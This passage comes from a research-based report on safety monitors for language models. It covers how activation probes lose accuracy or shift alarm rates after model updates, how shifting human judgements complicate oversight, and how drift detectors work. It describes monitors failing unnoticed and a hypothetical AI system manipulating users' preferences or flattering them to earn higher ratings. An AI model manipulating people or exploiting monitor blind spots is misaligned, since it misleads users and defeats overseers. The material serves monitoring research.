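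| Unsafe requests among safe ones that sound similar | 0.993 | −0.005 | 8% | −1.7 points |

Privacy probes did worst. Quantization caused only 16 of the 768 large drops, so after fine-tuning alone, more than 80% of the privacy cells lost at least 0.05. Duan suggests that personal details are a narrow feature of the text that training easily displaces, and that some of the fine-tunes had taught the models to handle such details differently. The second explanation can't account for most of the loss, because in a follow-up experiment privacy probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 after each of three fine-tunes, including safety training.

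The order of the other tasks may not hold elsewhere. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, used XSTest, the same prompt set as Duan's most stable task. After they trained Qwen2.5-7B to refuse harmful requests, ordinary probes lost an average of 5 to 8 points of AUROC (on a scale of 0 to 100). A few layers with large losses lower an average more than a median, which may explain part of the difference from Duan's result.

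The updated models still contained most of the information the probes needed. When Duan trained new probes on these models in 42 of the cells, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Nearly all of the added error was therefore recoverable, in the sense used in the first section.

Duan could also partly predict which probes would degrade, using facts available before the update, such as a probe's layer and original accuracy. The predictions were more accurate than simple averages for unfamiliar kinds of update, but only slightly so for an unfamiliar model. They could help a developer decide which probes to recheck first.

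### When the ranking holds but the alarm rate moves

AUROC doesn't measure whether a deployed probe still raises the right number of alarms. Shire and Kim (2026) measured this in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced each model with a later public version and changed nothing else. Their main results cover 18 cases from 16 updates, on models of up to 9 billion parameters.

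The worst case was the move from the base version of Mistral-7B, trained only to continue text, to its chat version. The false-positive rate on harmless prompts rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC fell by only 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 cases. None of the probes was stale by Duan's criteria.

A uniform shift in scores is enough to produce this result. In the first section's bell-curve example, harmless scores had mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a threshold of 2.33 flagged 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1.3, a prompt now needs an old score of only 1.03 to set off the alarm. With $\Phi$ as the share of a standard bell curve below a given value,

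$$1-\Phi(2.33)\approx 1\%,\qquad 1-\Phi(2.33-1.3)\approx 15\%.$$

As in that example, the AUROC doesn't change.

This simple model fits the Mistral case well. The probe's AUROC before the update was 0.917, which corresponds to two bell curves with means 1.96 standard deviations apart. The model then predicts that the share of harmful prompts caught rises from 36% to 82%. Shire and Kim measured a rise from 40% to 79%. The update had in effect lowered the probe's threshold without making it better at recognizing harm.

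Most updates also change how widely the scores spread. In the same model, if the spread grows by half and the mean stays at 0, the false-positive rate rises from 1% to 6%. Shire and Kim tried to reproduce the measured changes in 63 tests. They came within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change in 57 tests when they accounted for both the mean and the spread, and in 46 when they accounted for the mean alone.

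The table shows some of the 18 cases. Each ratio is an average over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts, so the first is slightly higher than 15.12 divided by 1.01.

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
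| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B, both chat | 1.03 | 74% → 70% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Tulu-3-8B, one training stage to the next | 0.78 | 83% → 78% | 0.987 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten cases, stayed within a factor of two in seven, and fell to about a twentieth in one. The last case is the most worrying because the probe missed more than twice as many harmful prompts as before, but the staff monitoring it would have noticed only that they had fewer alarms to check.

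Some of the smaller increases are uncertain. With 1,000 harmless prompts, a 1% threshold depends on the ten or so highest scores, so the rate on new prompts would often miss its target even without an update. Shire and Kim ran a stricter test that allows for this. It confirmed a change for only two of seven updates at a 1% target, but for six at a 5% target.

It isn't clear which kinds of update are most disruptive. The rate changed by at least a factor of two in eight of the nine cases in the first group, which were mostly moves from a base model to a chat model. That happened in only three of nine cases in the second group, mostly updates from one chat model to a later version. But Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts differently for the two groups, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

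They found a clearer pattern when they fine-tuned the base Mistral model themselves. Safety training moved the false-positive rate five to six times as far from its target, on a logarithmic scale, as training on general instructions did. The largest errors came after only 25 steps. By then the average harmless prompt had moved almost at right angles to $w$ (cosine 0.04), but so far that even the small part of the movement along $w$ changed the false-positive rate. They did only one training run for each dataset, but a developer who fixes a model's behaviour with a short round of safety training should still expect the probe's alarm rate to change.

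AUROC held up much better here than in Duan's tests. The median loss after Shire and Kim's own fine-tunes was about 0.009, compared with Duan's 0.037 for LoRA. The reason is not known, but the way they read the activations may be part of it. Shire and Kim picked the layer where each probe worked best and averaged over the whole prompt, while Duan used six fixed layers and only the prompt's last token (a word or part of one). At other layers, Shire and Kim saw AUROC fall by as much as 0.106. When they read only the last token, one update lowered AUROC by 0.048.

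### The size of the change is a poor guide

Some very large updates hardly affect a probe's ranking. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to the ordinary chat version and a distilled version of each. DeepSeek had made the distilled versions by training the base models on 800,000 examples prepared with its stronger R1 model.

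Tsatsos measured how far each update rotated the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. The angles were between 17° and 35°, yet AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a second set of prompts that was not used to train the probes. Larger angles did not go with larger losses in AUROC.

Geometry partly explains this. If safe and unsafe prompts formed two round clouds of equal size, a probe would keep a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation between them after a turn of $\theta$, or 87% for 30°. This formula predicts 82% to 86% for the distilled models, but the probes kept 88% to 98%, probably because part of the turn was in directions that don't affect their scores.

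Tsatsos concludes that developers can reuse such probes, but this conclusion applies only to how the probes rank prompts. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but harmful-sounding prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models.

Small changes in activations can also be misleading. Shire and Kim compared the activations of Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B using a standard similarity measure, on which 1 means identical up to rotation and scale. The similarity was at least 0.993 at every layer, but the probe's false-positive rate had tripled. Developers therefore have to measure the probe's alarms directly, because neither the amount of training nor the similarity of the activations is a reliable substitute.

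### Realigning the activations

One way to repair a probe is to translate the new activations back into the old ones. The developer runs the same prompts through both versions of the model, fits a map $A$ that brings each new activation $z'(x)$ close to the old activation $z(x)$, and gives $A z'(x)$ to the old probe. This realignment needs no labels, but it needs the old model or a store of its activations.

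Duan tried realignment on 216 cells, of which 111 needed repair. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70, and all 111 succeeded. The criterion is lenient, since a probe that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.65 would pass at 0.71, but the results were much better than it required. Privacy probes, originally at 0.855, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, and probes for harmful requests ended slightly above their original 0.951.

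Realignment is less reliable at restoring the alarm rate. Duan doesn't specify how to fit $A$, so Shire and Kim tried two common methods on 27 updates, including their own fine-tunes. With ridge regression, the false-positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27. With a map restricted to rotations and reflections, it was off by that much in 13. A map can be nearly right for most prompts but still get the top 1% of scores on harmless prompts wrong, and those scores determine the false-positive rate.

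AUROC had hardly fallen in these cases, so there was little for realignment to restore. Realignment seems most useful after updates that damage the monitor's ranking, as Duan's fine-tunes did. The developer still has to check the threshold after realigning.

### Resetting the threshold

If only the alarm rate has changed, the simplest fix is to choose a new $T$. The developer keeps the harmless prompts used to set the original threshold, runs them through the updated model, and sets $T$ so that the probe again flags 1% of them. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 stored prompts in the nine cases of their first group. On other harmless prompts, the false-positive rate then averaged between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

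A threshold reset with fewer prompts is less precise. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) used 100 harmless prompts to reset a threshold after fine-tuning, with a target rate of 5%. The rate on new prompts was between 4% and 9%. The new threshold depended on only the five or so highest scores, so errors of a few percentage points are not surprising.

The stored prompts also have to resemble the traffic the developer set the threshold for. All of these repairs assume that nobody has tampered with the update or the stored data.

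Resetting the threshold fixes the false-positive rate but can't restore detection that the probe has lost. In the worst Mistral case, the probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update and 35% after the reset. The loss can be larger. Duan's figures are for detection at a 5% false-positive rate, which is equivalent to a perfect reset, and privacy probes still caught a median of 13.8 points less.

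The stored prompts can also show whether a reset is necessary. Shire and Kim counted how many of them set off the alarm before and after each update in their first group. Across all the layers they tested, this simple count identified 94% of the cases in which the false-positive rate on other prompts had at least doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 89% of the rest. A rule based on Duan's AUROC criteria identified 2%. (General tests for changes in data, which a later section covers, react to many harmless changes as well.)

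### Probes designed to carry over

Bakker and Louizos tried to avoid the problem by changing what the probe reads. They choose a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors, and describe each new prompt by the angles between its activations and those of the anchors $a_1,\dots,a_k$:

$$r_i(x)=\arccos\frac{z(x)\cdot z(a_i)}{\lVert z(x)\rVert\,\lVert z(a_i)\rVert}.$$

The probe reads the list of angles instead of the activations. Rotating all the activations together, anchors included, would leave every angle the same.

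In their update experiment, Bakker and Louizos trained two Qwen models to refuse harmful requests, using 256 or 512 examples. The table gives the range of the average change in AUROC across four versions of the training, in points out of 100.

| Model | Ordinary probe | Anchored probe reading six layers together | Anchored probe reading one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −8.0 to −9.8 | −3.3 to −4.2 | −4.0 to −7.4 |
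| Qwen2.5-7B | −4.8 to −8.1 | −0.1 to −1.2 | −6.5 to −13.0 |

The six-layer version is clearly more robust, but much of the benefit may come from reading several layers at once rather than from the anchors. On the larger model, anchored probes that read one layer mostly did worse than ordinary ones. The results in the table also come from comparing new activations with the anchors' old ones. The argument about rotation suggests recomputing the anchors with the updated model, but when Bakker and Louizos did this, the six-layer probes did no better overall and sometimes did worse.

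Anchored probes can also work on a model that someone else trained separately, where an ordinary probe usually fails. On two safety datasets, transferred probes reached an AUROC of 84 and 86, compared with 88 and 95 for anchored probes trained directly on the target model. But transfer sometimes fails completely. A transferred probe that predicted whether a maths solution would be correct scored 52, close to chance, on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, although one trained on that model scored 79. Bakker and Louizos measured AUROC and detection at a fixed false-positive rate, but not alarms at a frozen threshold, so an anchored probe may still need a new $T$ after each update.

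### A simulated collapse

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a toxicity classifier on a model's activations. They then added random noise to the activations to imitate an update, without updating the model itself. The classifier's AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, no better than chance. But its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8.

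Sahoo and colleagues' formula implies that the noise that caused this turned the activations by about 31°, though they describe it as 2% of the size of the activations, or a turn of about 1°. They scaled each list of 896 activations to length 1, then added noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every number in it, so the total noise has a length of about $0.02\times\sqrt{896}\approx 0.6$.

Real updates can turn activations that far without similar damage. In Tsatsos's study, distillation turned the activations for individual prompts by roughly 16° to 38° on average, but the probes ranked prompts almost as well as before. Training does less damage because it tends to move the activations for similar prompts together, whereas random noise moves each prompt's activations in their own direction and destroys information. Realignment and a new threshold can both help after real updates, but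 neither could undo random noise.

Sahoo and colleagues also report a collapse when they added the same small vector to all the activations. This result is hard to explain, because the change should move all scores by nearly the same amount and leave the ranking almost intact. The collapse may be due to an error in the experiment. They caution that real updates may produce different drift and list the size of drift in production as an open question. Their advice not to rely on a classifier's confidence is still sound, since Xin and colleagues found the same weakness with real comments, but the experiment provides little evidence about how often updates break probes.

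### What counts as surviving

Each measure in these studies answers a different question about the probe.

| Measure | The probe survives if | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the old probe | It still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones | A threshold that is now in the wrong place |
| False-positive rate at the old threshold | It flags about as many harmless prompts as before | A loss of detection |
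| Detection after a threshold reset | It catches as many harmful prompts for the same number of false alarms | Errors that occur until someone resets the threshold |
| AUROC of a newly trained probe | The model's activations still contain the information | Any fault in the probe now in use |

For a monitor in use, the alarm rate at the old threshold matters first, because the monitor will still be using that threshold when the update goes live. Checking it requires only stored harmless prompts. The detection rate after the threshold is reset then shows whether a new threshold is enough or the probe needs to be realigned or retrained. Measuring this rate also requires labelled harmful prompts.

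Shire and Kim assume that developers leave a probe and its threshold unchanged when they update a model, but do not claim that any particular company does this. All five studies used open-weight models, most of them small, so the size of these effects in the largest commercial systems is unknown.

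## Which standard should an overseer follow when people change their minds?

For much of what overseers judge, such as whether a reply is kind, the only available standard is what people say when asked. If people would answer differently today, a developer has to decide whether the overseer should match their earlier answers or their current ones.

Suppose a reviewer rates a chatbot's blunt reply to a grieving user as acceptable in March and as unacceptable in October. She may have been tired in March, and might give either rating on any day. She may have read hundreds of similar conversations since then and noticed how badly people take bluntness. Her employer may have rewritten its guidelines. Or she may have been using the chatbot herself, and its constant flattery may have changed what she expects.

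These four explanations are noise, reflection, a change in written policy and influence by the AI system. Noise isn't drift, because her chance of giving each rating stays the same, and the remedy is to collect more ratings of the same case. The other three count as concept drift, but a developer might not want to treat them alike. A policy change is the easiest to handle, because it has a date and an author, and reviewers can relabel old cases under the new rules. Noise, reflection and influence are harder to tell apart, because the developer sees only a different rating.

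### How often people change their answers

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Each patient had eight characteristics, including years on the waiting list, number of children and drinking habits. Participants could complete up to five sessions of 60 comparisons, about two days apart. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, in a new layout each time so that people wouldn't recognise them. The results cover the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

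For each repeated comparison, a person's response stability is

$$\mathrm{RS}=\frac{\text{times the person chose their more frequent answer}}{\text{times the person saw the comparison}}.$$

The measure runs from 0.5, for someone who chose each patient equally often, to 1, for someone who always chose the same one. On average, people went against their usual choice in 6% to 20% of answers, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight characteristics favoured the same patient.

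People wavered more on comparisons they found difficult. Keswani and colleagues argue from this that the wavering isn't just random noise, but fixed preferences with some noise would produce the same pattern. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person whose preferences never change still picks the lower-scoring option 6% of the time when the scores differ by 2.75, and 20% of the time when they differ by 1.39.

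Response stability pools repeated answers from the same session with those from different sessions. Comparing the two would be a better test of whether people changed their minds. If someone gives two different answers to the same question within 22 minutes, the average length of a session, the cause is probably noise. Real changes of mind would make answers differ more between sessions than within them.

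To look for changes in how people decide, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model (a logistic regression) to each person's answers in each session. They then used the models from two sessions to predict the same 10,000 random comparisons. Model stability is the agreement between those predictions after allowing for chance:

$$\mathrm{MS}=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-p_{\text{exp}}}{1-p_{\text{exp}}},$$

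where $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of comparisons on which the two models agree and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 85% and chance would give 50%, model stability is 0.7.

Noise lowers this measure too, since two models fitted to 60 noisy answers each will differ even if the person hasn't changed. But distant sessions agreed less than adjacent ones, which constant noise shouldn't cause. Although the correlation was weak (−0.12), this is the study's best evidence that people changed how they made decisions. The more consistent participants tended to rely on fewer characteristics as the sessions went on, perhaps because their priorities had become clearer or because they were bored.

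Inconsistent people were also harder to predict. The researchers split participants at the median of each stability measure and trained three kinds of AI model to predict their choices. Depending on the kind of model, the error rate was 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people in the less stable half on both measures than for the 147 in the more stable half on both. Some of that gap is unavoidable. If someone gives their less usual answer to a question one time in five, no model can correctly predict more than 80% of their answers to it on average.

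Keswani and colleagues then tested whether errors grow with time. They trained a model on one session of a person's answers and tracked its errors on that person's later answers, in batches of ten. In the least stable group, errors rose significantly when the model was trained on session 1, 3 or 4, and the rise was just short of significance for session 2. The rise was smaller for everyone else.

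This rise in errors looks like staleness but suggests tiredness more than a change in moral views, because a model trained on session 4 could only be tested on session 5, a single short sitting. The researchers had also chosen this group partly because its answers differed between sessions.

The study lasted two weeks at most, and people who completed all five sessions took about eight days on average. It therefore can't show how much moral judgements change over the months or years that a developer might keep an overseer. The participants were also members of the public making hypothetical choices, not doctors making real ones.

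*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks, but asked about everyday preferences such as food and work style. About every two weeks, participants named a new experience they had planned, rated six preferences it might affect, and rated them again at the next survey. Of these experiences, 470 took place and had complete ratings. After 17.5% of those, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Large changes within weeks therefore seem fairly common, but the figure includes noise and changes that would have happened without the experience. About 87% of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training, so they don't represent the public, but they may resemble the people who label data for overseers.

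### Standards that change during grading

People can also revise their standard within a single batch of cases. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues call this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine developers build automated checks for a language model that picked out well-known names from tweets. The developers graded some of the model's outputs as good or bad, and software chose the checks that best matched their grades.

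Some developers wanted to add criteria after seeing a kind of mistake they hadn't expected. Others reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to pass those in which most items were proper nouns.

Even in this small case, it is hard to tell whether the developers realised on reflection that their rule was needlessly strict, or whether the model's limits influenced them to lower it.

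When someone calibrates a judge on a batch of human grades, the early and late grades may follow different rules. Consistent grades don't rule this out, since one developer twice marked an output as bad only to match earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't fully settle their criteria before they see outputs. Their study had nine participants, too few to establish how common or how large the effect is.

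Ji and Chen (*Pref-GUIDE*, 2025) looked for a similar shift in the scores that 50 people gave to AI agents learning simple games, in sessions of 5 to 10 minutes. They suspect that people reward exploration at first and later expect the agent to head for its goal. Their plots show that similar behaviour often got very different scores, but not when each score was given, so noise would explain the plots equally well.

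### Simulated changes of mind

Researchers can't observe exactly when or why a real person's preferences change, so some simulate the change. Li and colleagues generated six months of conversations for each of 360 artificial users. Occasionally a life event, such as becoming a chief executive, changes some of a user's preferences, and the user mentions the event but not the new preferences. The model under test then has to pick the reply that suits the user's current preferences from five options. If a preference has changed, the options usually include a reply that suits the old one.

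The best of 25 models was right 52.8% of the time. Scores were low partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models got wrong without the conversations. When models were wrong about a changed preference, they had a consistent but modest tendency to choose the outdated reply. They chose it 29.2% of the time on average, compared with 25% if their errors had been evenly spread.

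Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, scored 27% and 58% on 200 questions when given only the relevant conversations. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. An overseer that tries to follow individual users may therefore do better by asking them what they prefer than by inferring it from old conversations.

In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) used real ratings that 1,500 people had given to replies from 21 language models. They trained a small model to choose the reply each person would like best, then reversed some people's ratings, so that their favourite reply became their least favourite. When 75% of people had their ratings reversed, a model that never updated averaged a rating of 0.480 on a scale from 0 to 1, worse than choosing at random (0.537). Their method, which experiments more with people whose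 ratings it has recently predicted badly, averaged 0.667. When nobody's preferences changed, it did no better than ordinary updating (0.681 against 0.684).

Few real people reverse all their opinions at once, and the simulated reversal almost guaranteed that the model that never updated would fail. Simulations like these can test whether a system keeps up with a given change, but not how often real people change that way. They also can't show whether a system *should* keep up, because the researchers decided in advance that the newest preference was correct. The *PEARL* method responds to its own prediction errors whatever their cause, so it would follow a user who had been manipulated as readily as one who had thought carefully.

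### Whose judgement counts

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They write $\theta$ for everything in a person's state of mind that affects how they evaluate an outcome, and $R_\theta$ for the scores the person would give in that state. Most training methods assume a single, fixed $R$. In their model, $\theta$ can change, including through the AI system's own actions, so a developer has to choose which $\theta$ to use when scoring each action.

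Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing a standard. The main positions are to follow people's original judgement, their current one, or the one they would reach on reflection, or not to follow any judgement the system itself caused.

One of their examples, with some added detail, shows how these positions differ. In January, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Over the following months, the assistant soothes her worries because that keeps her satisfied. In June, she asks it for a burger. The invented scores below show how much better or worse each action is than leaving Alice to order for herself.

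| Action | Alice in January | Alice in June | Alice on reflection | Alice in June if the assistant hadn't influenced her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | **+10** | −10 | −2 | −4 |
| Order the burger | −10 | **+10** | −4 | +2 |
| Order a healthier burger | +4 | +2 | **+10** | +5 |
| Order the burger and remind her of her goal | −4 | +6 | +3 | **+8** |

Each position implies a different action. Only the scores from January and June could come from asking Alice. The others are estimates of what she would have said in circumstances that never arose.

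An overseer could follow the person's **original judgement**, as a developer roughly does by training a system on a fixed reward model. This respects people who deliberately bind themselves, as Alice did. The strongest objection is that it locks in early mistakes. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learned a user's preferences while he still endorsed unhealthy ways of thinking, and that keeps encouraging those ways of thinking.

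Holding an assistant to a person's original standard also doesn't prevent it from influencing them. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. An assistant that follows his original wish pushes him into that life and keeps him there. Defenders of the original standard can reply that people can set a date for reconsidering it. That is sensible, but it means accepting that a later judgement sometimes has to count.

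**The current judgement.** This avoids lock-in and gives the decision to the person who has to live with the result. But it also rewards a system for making people easier to please. Carroll and colleagues describe Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe in them. Showing him the first one scores −100. After that he is a believer, and each further one scores +100. Showing him none scores 0. Over $T$ steps, a system that always shows them earns

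$$-100+100(T-1)=100(T-2),$$

so converting Bob pays off from three steps onwards. By his original standard, the same behaviour would score $-100T$. Retraining on Bob's newer ratings wouldn't help, because he would only confirm his new preference.

The incentive is even stronger if people judge everything afterwards, because converting Bob is then worthwhile after a single step. Carroll and colleagues consider ordinary RLHF similar, because people compare answers after reading them, and suggest that this may explain why models learn to flatter.

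One reply is to train the system only on immediate reactions, so that it gains nothing from slow manipulation, but this doesn't stop influence that works at once, such as clickbait. Another reply is to take ratings from reviewers who don't use the system themselves. This gives the system fewer chances to influence them, but criteria drift suggests that just reading its outputs can shift a reviewer's standard.

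The most attractive ideal is the judgement people would reach on reflection, because a considered judgement is presumably what the developer wanted from reviewers. But nobody can observe that judgement, so a developer who claims to know it may just be substituting their own opinion.

Developers can still approximate it by showing reviewers their conflicting answers, giving them more time and information, and asking for their reasons. Keswani and colleagues also recommend collecting reasons, since choices alone don't reveal why someone changed their mind. But more thought may not make answers more consistent. In the kidney study, people who took longer to decide were slightly less consistent, perhaps because they found the choices harder.

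**An overseer could follow people's changes of mind unless the supervised system caused them.** That would remove the reward for converting Bob. But some influence is welcome, and tutors and therapy chatbots exist to change people. When Carroll and colleagues required a system to let people's preferences develop exactly as they would have without it, doing nothing was the only acceptable behaviour in most of their examples. The overseer would also have to estimate how people would have changed without the system.

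Carroll and colleagues propose allowing influence if every version of the person would be at least as happy with the result as with the system doing nothing. If $\pi$ is the system's behaviour and $\pi_0$ is doing nothing, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big]\quad\text{for every }\theta.$$

Ordering Alice the healthier burger passes because it is the only action without a negative score. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes, because the two versions of him want opposite things. The condition rules out any action that scores negatively in even one state of mind the person could reach, including those that only manipulation would produce.

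Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single rule works everywhere. An overseer that enforces a company's standards can reasonably default to the current written policy, applied by reviewers who have had time to reconsider the hard cases. The developer could also ask people who have had little contact with the system to label some cases. If their labels drift from the regular reviewers' labels, contact with the system is a likely cause, but the developer would still have to find out whether the reviewers had learned something from it or only lowered their expectations.

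## How can staleness be detected with few new labels?

A few hundred new human labels are usually enough to detect that an overseer's error rate has doubled from 5% to 10%, but detecting smaller rises can take thousands. Detectors that use no labels are cheaper, but they can't detect a change in the right answers if nothing else changes, and they often react to harmless changes. Rare harms are the hardest to monitor because a random sample of traffic contains few of them.

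### Detectors that track errors

A developer can send a random sample of an overseer's verdicts to reviewers, who mark each one right or wrong. The Drift Detection Method raises an alarm when the share of wrong verdicts rises too far above its lowest level. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced it in 2004. If $p_i$ is the share of wrong verdicts after $i$ labels, its standard error is

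$$s_i=\sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{i}}.$$

The method stores the values $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$ from the point where $p_i+s_i$ was lowest. It issues a warning when $p_i+s_i$ reaches $p_{\min}+2s_{\min}$ and signals drift at $p_{\min}+3s_{\min}$.

Suppose an overseer has got 50 of its first 1,000 verdicts wrong, and this 5% error rate is its lowest so far. The standard error is 0.0069, so the warning level is about 0.064 and the drift level about 0.071. If the error rate then doubles to 10%, the running error rate $p_i$ rises slowly because it still includes the first 1,000 verdicts. Reaching the drift level takes about 390 more labels. If the error rate had stayed at 5% for 10,000 labels before doubling, it would take about 960. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* describes a variant designed to reduce this loss of sensitivity.

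Gama and colleagues used the method to decide when to retrain a model and which data to keep. On Australian electricity prices, a model trained only on data since the last change got 10.4% of its predictions for the final day wrong, compared with 18.7% for a model trained on all earlier data. The method never raised an alarm on census data from a single point in time, where no drift was expected.

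The Page–Hinkley test adds up deviations from the average, as *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) explains. In its usual form, it scores each wrong verdict as 1 and each right one as 0, subtracts the average so far and a small allowance from that score, and adds the result to a running total. While the error rate is steady, the allowance makes the total tend to fall. The test raises an alarm when the total rises more than a chosen amount above its lowest point.

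Increasing that distance delays the alarm but makes false alarms rarer. If the average error rate is 5%, the allowance is one percentage point, and the error rate rises to 10%, each new label adds about 0.04 to the total, ignoring the slow rise in the average. With a distance of 10, the alarm comes after about 250 labels, and false alarms occur roughly once in 10,000 labels when nothing has changed. With a distance of 20, the delay doubles to about 500 labels, but false alarms fall to about one in half a million.

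The ADWIN detector, from Bifet and Gavaldà's *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (2007), keeps a window of recent results and doesn't require a guess about how quickly change will come. As *Scalable Detection of Concept Drifts on Data Streams with Parallel Adaptive Windowing* describes it, ADWIN adds the newest result, then tries every way of splitting the window into an older and a newer part that are both reasonably large. If the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the oldest result and tries again. The window therefore grows during stable periods and shrinks after a change.

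Bifet and Gavaldà prove limits on how often the change detector ADWIN raises false alarms and misses real changes. Pears and Sakthithasan report that their detector, which keeps a random sample of past results, raises fewer false alarms than ADWIN and detects about as many real changes.

An alarm from any of these detectors shows only that the overseer and the reviewers disagree more often than before. This may be because the reviewers changed, which a developer can check with an anchor set.

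### Detectors that use no labels

A developer can also compare this month's inputs or scores with last month's. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test works on one number per case, such as a monitor's harm score. For every possible score, it compares the shares of old and new cases at or below that score, then takes the largest gap. A gap above about 0.061 is significant at the 5% level with 1,000 cases in each batch, and the threshold falls to about 0.006 with 100,000 in each. *Detecting Concept Drift in the Presence of Sparsity* (2022) describes a version that compares the latest cases in a sliding window with the older ones.

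Maximum mean discrepancy can compare whole texts, once a model has turned each text into a list of numbers. It needs a function $k$ that measures how similar two texts are. If $x$ and $x'$ are random old texts and $z$ and $z'$ random new ones, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')]+\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,z)].$$

The result is zero if old and new texts come from the same distribution, and positive if texts resemble others from their own batch more than those from the other batch. To check whether a positive result could be due to chance, the developer shuffles the dates many times and counts how often the shuffled batches differ at least as much.

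Another option is to track the overseer's confidence. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) use it to estimate a minimum error rate. They choose a cut-off for uncertainty on old, labelled data, then measure what share of new cases exceed it. Suppose 3% of the old cases were above the cut-off even though the overseer got them right. If 15% of new cases are above it, the overseer's error rate is at least 12%.

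This holds only if correct but uncertain cases have not become more common, or if confident mistakes at least offset the increase. Checking that requires labels. In tests on images, the alarm did not go off when nothing had changed, and went off within 25 steps when the images were severely corrupted. But Schirmer and colleagues designed the method for models that keep adapting to new data. When they left a model fixed, as most overseers are, the assumption failed throughout the severe corruption. Xin and colleagues' toxicity classifier had a different problem. Its confidence hardly changed as it began to miss more toxic content.

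Developers can also run two overseers on the same cases and track how often they disagree. If they disagree on 10% of yes-or-no verdicts, one of them must be wrong each time, so their error rates add up to at least 10%. At least one overseer is therefore wrong at least 5% of the time. Agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy, because two overseers trained on the same outdated labels can make the same mistakes.

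None of these methods can detect a change in the right answers if the inputs stay the same. For example, the shop from the first section no longer allows its chatbot to mention past purchases. If 4% of replies mention them, an overseer that still approves those replies now has an error rate four percentage points higher. But the overseer still receives the same kinds of replies and gives them the same scores with the same confidence, and any second overseer disagrees with it just as often. A detector that relies on this information is no more likely to raise an alarm after the change than before it.

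Label-free detectors also react to harmless changes. With enough data, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can detect almost any change in the scores. If every score rises by 0.02 standard deviations, the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions is about 0.008, which would usually set off the alarm with 100,000 cases in each batch. Yet a monitor that used to flag 1% of harmless cases would still flag only about 1.05% of them.

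Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that developers should distinguish harmful from harmless shifts rather than covariate shift from label shift. In one example, the share of cases in one class falls from 70% to 30%, but the two classes are so far apart that the best classifier's error rate rises only from about 2% to 3%. They also distorted images of handwritten digits in several ways. Moving the digit within the image was arguably the least noticeable distortion, but the only one that consistently harmed the classifier's performance.

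Label-free alarms are most useful for deciding when to buy more labels. (After a model update, a developer can also count a probe's alarms on stored harmless prompts.)

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time someone runs it. If a developer tests a new batch every week for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is

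$$1-0.95^{52}\approx 93\%.$$

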